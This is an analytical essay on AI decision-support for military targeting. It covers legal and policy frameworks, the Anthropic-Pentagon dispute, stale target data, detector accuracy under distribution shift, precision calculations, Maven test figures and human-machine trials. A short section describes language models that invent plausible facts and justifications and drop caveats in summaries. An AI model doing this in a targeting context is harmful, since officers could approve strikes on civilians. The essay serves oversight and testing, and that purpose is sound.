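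NATO and Britain avoid the problem of scope by writing rules for AI in general. NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, calls for clear human responsibility and steps to minimise bias in any AI application. The British Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in 2022, with ethical principles for all defence AI, and followed it in 2024 with *JSP 936*, an internal directive on making AI dependable. *JSP 936* covers a British ranking tool because the tool uses AI, so nobody has to decide whether it counts as part of a weapon. But because the same document has to suit both a targeting system and a program that forecasts demand for spare parts, it can't be very specific about either.

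### The Pentagon's strategy and the proposals in Congress

American policy in 2026 has put speed of adoption first. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. He also told the department to make its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, as reported in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, testified in May that Maven's engineers work beside military users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". As evidence of success in Operation Epic Fury, Stanley cited a fourfold increase in users, an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption and faster coordination of targeting. This is evidence of use and speed, not of whether anyone's judgement has improved.

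NSPM-11, the June memorandum, covers decision support because it applies to all AI in national security. It calls for testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It also makes commanders accountable at every level, but that passage concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The memorandum doesn't specify what a person must check before approving a target.

Critics have asked Congress to put firmer rules into law. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that the executive can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise directives without congressional approval. On 16 September, as Oliverio reported, witnesses told a hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions. The host appears to have been the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that can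 publicise problems but has no power to legislate. The notice for the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* hearing names decision-support systems as a separate subject and lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow people to supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording covers decision support, but the bill doesn't describe the judgement it requires.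 The records would help an inspector see why the software selected a building, but not necessarily why the officer agreed. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft's nuclear clause has the same gap as the older rules. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but would still permit AI to help choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning that use too in a separate bill, but the committee left that ban out of the draft.

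A House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, goes further on AI advice. Introduced by members of both parties in July, it would for five years require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This duty is the most concrete in any of the American texts, and an inspector could check compliance fairly easily. Its value depends on what counts as a source. If a program flags a building because of an old database entry, an analyst who looks up the same entry by hand has used a non-AI source without learning anything new.

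Axios considered the annual defence bill the most likely way for any such limits to pass. Congress was still working on that bill on 3 December 2026, when The Washington Sun published *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also set limits through its contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on contract terms without those safeguards. When Anthropic refused in early 2026, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work.

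The government argues that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools, because a company with a veto might use it in the middle of a war. NSPM-11 later made this general policy, under which no supplier may be able to block, degrade or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic argued in court that the government was punishing it for speaking out about the risks. Its case for keeping the limits has some force as long as the law behind "any lawful use" sets so few requirements for how reliable a system must be. But a private contract is an odd place to settle military policy, because the public can't vote on it and another supplier may sign without the limits.

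In August a federal court in California found one designation of Anthropic to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

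Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have kept Claude out of decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Claude is reportedly part of Maven Smart System, and NOTUS cites reports that it helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Anthropic drew its line in much the same place as Directive 3000.09, between machines that attack and machines that advise. Even if both limits were accepted in full, the officer would have no more time to review a recommendation.

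### The US-China statements

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Taken literally, this would cover advice as well as weapons. But no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) ("SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for AI). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Even a signed agreement in Bessent's terms would allow an officer to approve AI advice after only a glance, the practice that worries critics most, because the officer would still be involved.

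### The rules compared

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | What it asks of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, all parties to a conflict | Yes, through the person who decides on the attack | Verify the target, take feasible precautions, refuse if civilian harm would be excessive |
| Weapons reviews under Additional Protocol I | Yes, for member states; the US reviews weapons under its own policy | Disputed | Nothing directly, but reviewers can set conditions of use |
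| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Yes, within the Pentagon; officials can waive the senior review | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon system | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with training |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, for US national security agencies | Yes | No specific check before a strike |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill | Only if enacted | Yes, where AI helps to plan attacks | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", undefined |
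| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Only if enacted | Yes, where AI generates targets | Verify each target with a non-AI source for five years |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | Learn the system's limits and guard against automation bias |
| UN guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | No | No | Remain responsible for decisions on using weapons |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 | No | Yes, as part of military AI | No specific check before a strike |
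| NATO AI principles | Politically, not legally | Yes | Judgement, care and clear responsibility |
| British *JSP 936* | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence | Yes | Take responsibility for AI and manage its risks |
| US-China statements (November 2026) | No | Apparently, in Bessent's account | Be involved in military decisions made with AI |

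## Checking the data behind a recommendation

An officer who has to verify a target needs to know what training data and live data the recommendation is based on. Training data are the examples engineers used to build the model, such as thousands of images with the trucks marked. Live data are what the software reads when someone uses it, such as a satellite image taken that morning or a database entry that lists a building as a barracks.

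Suppose a tool wrongly marks a clinic as a barracks. The training images may have included many barracks with walled courtyards but no clinics with them, so the model labels every walled clinic a barracks. Or the model may be sound, but the database still lists an army unit that left years ago. An analyst can check by correcting the database entry and running the tool again. If the mistake remains, the training data are the more likely cause.

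| | Training data | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Examples have wrong labels or don't resemble local conditions | An entry is old, missing or attached to the wrong place |
| How the error shows | The same mistake in many places, often in one kind of terrain or weather | One place is wrong while similar places are right |
| Who can correct it | The developer, who must relabel examples, retrain the model and test it again | The agency that owns the entry, and then everyone who holds a copy |
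| What the officer can do meanwhile | Stop using the tool for that task or area | Hold the target back and report the entry |

### How labelled images produce a detector

To build a detector, people draw a box around each vehicle in each training image and choose a label for it. The model then predicts where the boxes should go. A program measures how far the predictions are from the human boxes and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, often millions of them, to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, most predictions match the human boxes. Engineers test the model on images not used in training and set a confidence threshold for showing a detection to the user. A lower threshold finds more vehicles but also produces more false alarms.

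ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* explains that an AI system identifies a missile by how closely it matches the objects labelled "missiles" in its training data. The system has no separate definition of a missile, so the labels are the standard even when they are wrong. If the annotators marked armoured ambulances as troop carriers, the system will do the same. This will count as correct in testing, because the same people labelled the test images.

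The number of training images, which suppliers like to advertise, is a poor guide to the quality of the data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers cite more than 800,000 training frames. At 24 frames per second, that is a little over nine hours of footage. The comparison is slightly unfair because engineers may have picked the frames from many different scenes, but a buyer should ask whether they did. Footage of the same few vehicles on one test range would prepare the system poorly for a war somewhere else.

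### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight families of publicly available detectors performed on military images that were not in their training data. The images showed people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles at a French military site and in snowy conditions near Kongsberg in Norway, sometimes partly hidden by trees or rain. The task was easy in one respect, because the detectors did not have to distinguish between types of vehicle, such as a tank and a van.

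The best family still only approached 30 per cent average precision. This score combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are real, and it counts a detection only if the box fits well enough. A score of 30 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the detector was wrong 70 per cent of the time. Liezenga and colleagues then trained the models further on drone images of Chinese cities, which improved their results on the aerial images but worsened them on the ground images. All the aerial images came from France and all the ground images from Norway, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the camera angle from that of the snow. It does support the conclusion that developers still need training images from the setting where a force will use the detector.

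A vehicle detector can become less accurate in a new region even when the camera angle stays the same. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon et al., 2025), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, attributes this to differences such as road networks, urban layouts, vehicle types and lighting. The researchers collected images from the new region and labelled only whether a vehicle was present, which is much quicker than drawing a box around each one. They then used an image generator to create artificial, fully labelled pictures of the region from these images. Detectors trained with the artificial pictures scored 4 to 23 per cent higher than detectors trained only on the original region. The gain roughly indicates how much local data helps, though artificial images are useful only if they resemble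 the real place.

Changing the sensor causes similar problems. Infrared cameras work at night, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences in sensor, altitude, weather and time of day, both between and within collections of infrared drone images. A truck with a warm engine can look quite different in infrared from the same truck after a night in the cold. Maven's accuracy also falls by more than half in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times.

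A good score on a standard test may hide these problems. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticises a widely used set of aerial test images for concentrating on particular places and times. A detector could score well on such a set by relying on an incidental feature of the location, much as the wolf detector relied on snow.

Enemies also create shifts on purpose. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half the targets because they are camouflaged. A developer can collect images of the camouflaged vehicles and retrain the model, but the enemy can then change the camouflage. The ICRC warns that deception can quickly make training data obsolete, and that operators cannot detect some deliberate manipulations of a model's input. An accuracy figure from last year's campaign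 may therefore be of little use, even if the terrain and sensors are the same.

### When the label is a proxy

Two annotators will usually agree on whether a clear image shows a truck, but they can't see whether a person belongs to an armed group. Developers therefore use a proxy, something they can measure that tends to go with membership. According to Wood and colleagues, who rely mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Lavender scores people on features such as their phone and message records, their social media connections and how often they move house.

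A displaced father whose brother joined an armed group may move often and call fighters, as a fighter in hiding may well do, and a doctor may have hundreds of contacts on every side. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that software could flag somebody for having gone to the same school as a combatant. The ICRC mentions that a system that treats a weapon as the sign of a fighter might misidentify police officers, who carry weapons legitimately.

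Better technology solves only part of this problem. A model might have accurate records of a person's calls and movements and still be wrong about them, because the pattern doesn't mean what the developers assumed. More phone records won't fix that error. Somebody has to establish independently who a sample of the flagged people are and compare the findings with the model's scores.

Using proxies as leads is defensible, since analysts relied on indirect signs long before they had this software, and a program at least applies the same criteria to everyone. However, a mistaken assumption in a scoring tool affects every person in the database on the same day, rather than only the cases one analyst handles.

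### Past strikes as training examples

Suppose software flags 100 people as fighters, but 20 of them are civilians. The force attacks all 100 and, since nobody investigates who they were, records 100 enemy fighters killed. If developers add these records to the training data as confirmed examples, the next model will learn from 20 civilians labelled "fighter" and will probably flag more people like them. Testing the original software against the same records would make it look perfect, although it was right only 80 times in 100. The records also leave out fighters the software missed because their habits didn't fit the pattern it looks for, so the new model has no examples to help it find others like them.

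Viveros Álvarez suggests that if fighters misused one school bus or ambulance, software might come to treat all such vehicles as legitimate targets. One case would rarely have this effect on a model trained on many thousands of examples, but the error becomes more plausible if each strike on a bus adds another "confirmed" military bus to the data.

Routine reports after a strike may not correct the error. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, the early stages of US military damage assessment cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target, and analysts review the whole body of intelligence only in a third stage. A collapsed roof is good evidence that the bomb hit the house, but not that a commander lived there. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a force reuses such records because, as Viveros Álvarez notes,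 armed forces often keep their training data secret. An inspector with access should check that developers label a past target "unknown" unless somebody established its identity from evidence not used in the original recommendation.

### How an old entry becomes a confident recommendation

Outdated data can mislead an officer even when the software makes no mistake. In a hypothetical case, an analyst records a building as a barracks in a target database in 2016. The soldiers leave in 2020 and a clinic moves in, but nobody updates the entry. In 2026 a ranking tool still treats the building as a barracks. It correctly calculates the distance to a road the enemy uses, correctly applies the commander's priorities, and puts the building near the top of the list with a score of 92 per cent.

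The score reflects how well the entry fits the criteria, but not the entry's age. Suppose the tool is right 92 times in 100 when its entries are up to date, but one in five entries of this age no longer describes the building. The screen still shows 92, but the officer should expect a real barracks only about 74 times in 100 (0.92 × 0.8).

This kind of error predates machine learning. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* lists three basic failures: the technique for locating the headquarters was severely flawed, none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location, and the review process caught neither mistake. In USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China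 Embassy Bombing*, an official said that the embassy had moved in 1996, but that a 1997 map still showed it in the old part of the city, with an unidentified building at the new address.

Staff compared the Air Force's target list with a database, but the comparison failed to identify the building, according to a news report reproduced in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000). A reviewer can't tell from an empty result alone whether a building has no protection or nobody has recorded what it is.

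Joining databases can hide an entry's age. Fusion software might combine the 2016 barracks entry with a phone signal from 2024 and a satellite image from last week. If the joined record shows only the date of its latest update, it looks a week old, even though the image shows only that the building is still standing. Joining them can also hide an entry's origin. If two other agencies copied the 2016 entry, the officer sees three databases in agreement and may count one analyst's report three times. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, in which a single sensor floods the system with data and both people and computers give that data too much weight.

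Keeping databases separate isn't safe either. At least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. An analyst can therefore record a change to a building in one system without the people who choose targets ever seeing it. It is better to connect the databases and keep a separate date and source for every fact in the joined record.

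The official US database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. In the mid-2010s, some of its target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the database did not meet current needs. The Defense Intelligence Agency began developing a replacement, MARS, in 2018. Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) reported one delay, and The Decoder now reports that the transition is years behind schedule. MARS should bring in new information faster, but it will also take in many more types of data, so analysts will need clear records of each item's source.

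### Language models

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven Smart System uses language models such as Claude to scan and summarise documents. These summaries draw on both live data from the documents and facts and habits the model learned from its training text, and a reader can't tell which of the two a given sentence came from. If no document states how many soldiers are in a compound, the model may supply a plausible number, because reports about compounds usually contain one.

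Probasco and colleagues write that the justifications these models fabricate tend to match what the user expects, and they cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A reviewer should therefore ask for the passage that supports each statement and read it, because a fluent explanation is not independent evidence.

Lost caveats are harder to catch than invented facts. An intelligence report might say that an untested source claimed in March that a compound "may" contain a command post, and a summary might shorten this to "The compound contains a command post." A check for invented facts would find nothing wrong, because the compound and the command post both appear in the report. But the summary leaves out the doubt, the date and the fact that the source was untested, and anyone who summarises it can't recover them.

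The wording of a prediction also affects what a reader can question. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that shows a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one that states that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with certain indicators. The second version lets an officer ask how many past cases there were and whether the current situation resembles them.

Errors from the training text are the hardest to trace. Suppliers rarely publish everything they used, so a military user usually can't find out which page led a model to report that a brigade is in a particular town, or how old that page is. The brigade may have moved since the supplier finished training the model. Wood and colleagues point out that software for analysing intercepted speech might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its developers didn't train it on the dialect. A summary in clean English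 would then hide the doubtful translation.

Language models can also help find bad data. Albergotti argues that AI can take in far more information than human analysts, and that even an internet search might have revealed the school in Iran. A force could use a model to look for documents that contradict a target entry, and have a person read whatever it finds. A false contradiction would take up some of an analyst's time, so mistakes do less harm in this role than in confirming targets, where they can kill people.

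### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer should first check when somebody last observed the relevant fact, not just when the entry was last edited. A building can stand for decades but change use in a week, so evidence about its use needs a much shorter age limit than evidence about its structure. Comparing a current image with one from the time of the original entry can reveal a new wall, a separate entrance or a playground. Software can warn about old entries automatically, but commanders may ignore the warnings, as they reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab. An inspector should therefore ask to see how people responded to past warnings.

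The next task is to trace each source back to an original observation and count the observations. Three databases containing copies of the same report count as one observation, while a recent image and the account of a witness who has been inside the building count as two, as long as the witness's account didn't influence whoever interpreted the image. The ICRC considers it unlikely that relying on one system's output would satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources.

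To judge how closely local conditions match the training conditions, the reviewer needs a list from the developer of the places, seasons, sensors and altitudes in the training images. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting landmines from drones and ground vehicles, is a useful model for reporting the results. It plots each detector's score in familiar conditions against its score in changed ones, which shows how much performance drops. If a supplier has only the score for familiar conditions, the unit could label a few hundred recent local images by hand and compare the labels with the detector's output. Labels for whether a vehicle is present, like those Fang and colleagues used, would be enough for a rough check.

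Finally, the reviewer should ask what the data might be missing. If a school had opened in the building, would anyone have recorded it, and in which database? Public maps and business listings are easy to check, and some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. But a school's absence from a public map proves little in a town where few institutions list themselves. If nobody has surveyed the town for schools and clinics since 2016, finding nothing on the no-strike list is evidence only about the town as it was then.

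## Testing the system and the people who use it

A reviewer who has checked the data knows where a recommendation might go wrong, but not how often it does. To find out, testers run the software on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. Suppliers tend to report the result as a single percentage, which can mean several different things.

### What an accuracy figure can mean

If a tool judges whether people belong to an armed group, its sensitivity is the share of members that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-members that it does not flag. Its precision is the share of the people it flags who are members. An unexplained figure, such as the 90 per cent reported for Lavender, could be any of these.

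An officer looking at a flagged name needs to know the tool's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common armed group members are in the population as well as on the tool. In an invented example, 30,000 of a region's 1,000,000 people belong to an armed group, and the tool correctly classifies 90 per cent of members and 90 per cent of non-members. It flags 27,000 members and 97,000 of the 970,000 non-members, so only about 22 per cent of its flags are correct.

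| Invented case | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity both 90% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
| Sensitivity raised to 99% | 29,700 | 97,000 | 23% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| Original tool, but only 3,000 members in the region | 2,700 | 99,700 | 3% |

In general, for sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *b* of members in the population, precision = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). Non-members outnumber members by about 32 to 1 in the example, so mistakes about non-members affect precision most. The share of all answers that are correct is an even worse guide, because a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 97 per cent of the population.

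The choice of test cases can hide the problem. If testers use 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the original tool flags 900 members and 100 non-members, so its precision appears to be 90 per cent. This test measures sensitivity and specificity properly, but somebody has to recalculate precision for the region where the force will use the tool.

Small tests also make the calculation unreliable. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 1 non-member out of 100. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true error rate could be between almost zero and 5.4 per cent, so its precision in the region could be between 34 and nearly 100 per cent. If it wrongly flags 100 out of 10,000, the range for precision narrows to about 70 to 77 per cent. A force that wants a reliable figure therefore has to independently establish who thousands of ordinary people are, which is expensive.

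A second check that is also right 90 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, will confirm 24,300 of the 27,000 members and only 9,700 of the 97,000 others. This raises precision from 22 to 71 per cent. But another program that reads the same phone records would probably flag many of the same civilians.

Licence-plate cameras used by police in Roseville, California, had low precision. Of 1,427 alerts that a car was stolen or used in a felony, 71 per cent were wrong, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). The cameras could have produced this result while reading most plates correctly, because most passing cars are not wanted by police, and even a low error rate among those cars can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

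Many tools also attach a score to each flag. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right, so that flags scored at 90 per cent are correct about 90 times in 100. Testers check this by grouping past flags by score and counting how many in each group were correct. If only 140 out of 200 flags with scores near 90 were correct, an officer should treat a score of 90 as a 70 per cent chance that the flag is correct. A tool can rank its targets in the right order and still be badly calibrated, and scores that are well calibrated in one region can be badly calibrated in another where real targets are rarer.

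### The published figures for Maven

In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. These figures come from a Bloomberg report of early 2024, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings. Air Force Times reported that Maven's success rate fell by more than half in bad weather. If it fell from 60 per cent, Maven would correctly identify fewer than 30 objects in 100 in those conditions, though the two figures may come from different tests.

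The comparison appears to measure how many objects each side recognised. It doesn't show how many false alarms each side raised or how long each took, and speed is a large part of the case for Maven. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes an analyst who noticed a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

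Earlier accuracy figures for Maven seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings, a week into the first combat trials in late 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The places and tests may have differed, but both figures could also be true of one detector. If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 90 rocks and bushes as vehicles, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 90 of its 170 detections, or 53 per cent, are wrong.

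Location changed the results as well. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after Maven arrived there, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, analysts searching a town of 50 square kilometres would have to reject 500 false detections.

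Testers could report these effects more usefully as a curve than as an average. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) propose a method for finding how bad the weather can get before a self-driving car's object detection falls below the required level of safety. From a similar result for Maven, a commander would learn how much fog or snow is too much, which they couldn't learn from an average over a year of mixed weather.

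Maven has probably improved since 2024, but no newer accuracy figure appears to be public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that performance has by all accounts "improved dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no error rate. The 60 per cent figure is therefore too old to quote as Maven's current accuracy. CSIS also argues that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour because people can quickly validate the AI's labels. A test of the software alone can't support that claim, which depends on how people and the software work together.

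### Testing people and software together

An officer quoted in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If an officer accepts everything, the team is exactly as accurate as the software. A more critical officer could make the team more or less accurate, so Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask what the person and machine can do as a single system in a given setting.

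Trials of such teams are possible on a small scale. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), people searched images for armed individuals with and without the help of a detector. With the detector, both the more and the less sensitive observers mistook unarmed people for armed ones less often (p = 0.01 and p = 0.03). The experiment also measured recognition errors, in which people look at a target but fail to recognise it. The detector made no difference to these errors among the more sensitive observers, and the improvement among the others was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). The detector therefore helped more with one kind of mistake than the other, and may have helped some people more than others.

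A military trial should compare how people alone, software alone, and people using the software perform on the same cases. Testers need cases with known answers. They can place real vehicles and decoys on a training range or use old cases that investigators have since resolved. The participants should be the staff who will do the job, working at the pace of a real operation. Each participant should judge some cases with the software's advice and others without it. Testers should vary which comes first, because the order may have affected recognition errors in the 2019 experiment (p = 0.055).

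Testers should also plant wrong advice. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a trial with 200 cases will contain only about four bad recommendations, too few to show how people respond. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones and include both missed and false targets. Testers can add only a limited number, because participants who notice frequent mistakes will become more suspicious than they would be at work.

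In a hypothetical trial to illustrate how to read the results, testers prepare 200 sites, of which 100 hold weapons and 100 only look as though they do. They make the software flag 20 of the lookalikes as holding weapons.

| Arrangement | Real sites found (of 100) | Lookalikes wrongly approved (of 100) | Correct answers (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80 | 10 | 170 |
| Software alone | 90 | 20 | 170 |
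| People with software | 92 | 17 | 175 |

People using the software approve 17 harmless sites for attack, compared with 10 when they work alone. A supplier could still call the trial a success, because the team of people and software gives the most correct answers overall. The planted mistakes can explain the extra approvals. Suppose people without advice wrongly approved 3 of the 20 lookalikes that the software flagged and 7 of the 80 it did not flag, while people with advice approved 15 of the 20 and 2 of the 80. Bad advice then caused twelve wrong approvals, while good advice prevented five. The force could change the display or require another source for flagged sites, and then run the trial again.

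Participants in a trial know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and they may take more care because testers are watching. A team that performs badly in a trial probably isn't ready to use the system, but a good result doesn't guarantee the same performance at the end of a 12-hour shift in a war.

### Plans have no answer key

Plans are harder to test than detectors. Testers can check whether a detector found a tank, but they can't observe what would have happened if a commander had chosen another plan. Good plans can also fail through bad luck. If one planner's plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and another's 50 per cent, testers would need nearly 400 attempts by each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and a commander can fight a particular battle only once.

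Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Engineers can use well-understood laws to predict where a ballistic missile will land, but an enemy commander is harder to predict because they may change plans in response to what the other side does. Some of this uncertainty will remain however much data a force collects, just as someone who has tossed a coin enough times to know it is fair still can't predict the next toss.

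Scoring plans by something easier to count can mislead. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how the US used enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the numbers to please their superiors, and the numbers didn't measure the enemy's determination to continue. In a later study, only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Developers who choose a planning model by its score in a war game could make a similar mistake, because the model may find plans that do well under the game's rules but would do badly in a war.

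Gallitelli sees some value in numbers, and mentions an analysis of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 that supports the use of force ratios and casualty estimates. Gallitelli's concern is that morale, leadership and surprise also affect the outcome and are hard to measure. The paper applies this concern to COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action (alternative military plans), and Gallitelli wants staff to treat such systems as tools rather than decision-makers.

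A former technology chief of Maven, cited by CSIS, says that the programme's language models already help analysts to interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An anonymous official says the models have made targeting five times as fast. Neither statement is evidence that the plans are good.

Testers can check the parts of a language model's plan that have right answers, such as whether the trucks have enough fuel, whether a bridge can carry tanks, whether a route passes a protected hospital and whether the reports the model cites exist. They can also give the model the same request 20 times, or list the units in a different order. If it recommends an attack in half the runs and a withdrawal in the other half, staff shouldn't rely on either answer.

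Testers need human judgement to assess the rest of the plan. Experienced officers can rate plans without knowing whether staff or the model wrote them, though they may favour the better-written plan over the one more likely to work. Opponents who are free to adapt can play against each plan in a war game. A 1988 US Congress publication criticised an earlier mathematical model of combat for possible bias and for its sensitivity to assumptions, so testers should repeat a game under different assumptions to see whether the same plan still wins. Unpublished exercises make better test cases than famous battles, because the model's training data probably includes how those battles ended.

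The comparison of three arrangements also works for planning, with plans made by staff alone, by the model alone, and by staff with the model. Testers could insert a flaw, such as a bridge that is too weak, and see whether the staff notice it, even though nobody can say which finished plan is best.

Probasco and colleagues warn against language models that companies advertise as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to drones. Nobody can test such a product on every task a user might give it, and users will probably try untested ones. A force can reduce this risk by approving the model for a short list of tasks and blocking the rest.

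### The Pentagon's test office and the 2025 cuts

The US military does two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check whether a system meets its specifications. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use the system successfully in realistic conditions, so it is where people and software should be tested together. The armed services run operational tests of their own systems, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them for the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests.

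In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians and 15 service members. He wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He also ended contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office had received about $350 million for that fiscal year, according to *Test subject*.

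Accounts of the size of the cut differ because they start from different numbers. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 people in post. It therefore lost about half its staff. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, a cut of about three-quarters.

There is a reasonable case for changing how weapons are tested, and former officials agree that reform is needed. Some told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office, DOT&E, might not affect safety, because the military services would keep testing, but that the office's second opinions might get worse. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes. DOT&E said in its *FY 2025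 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations".

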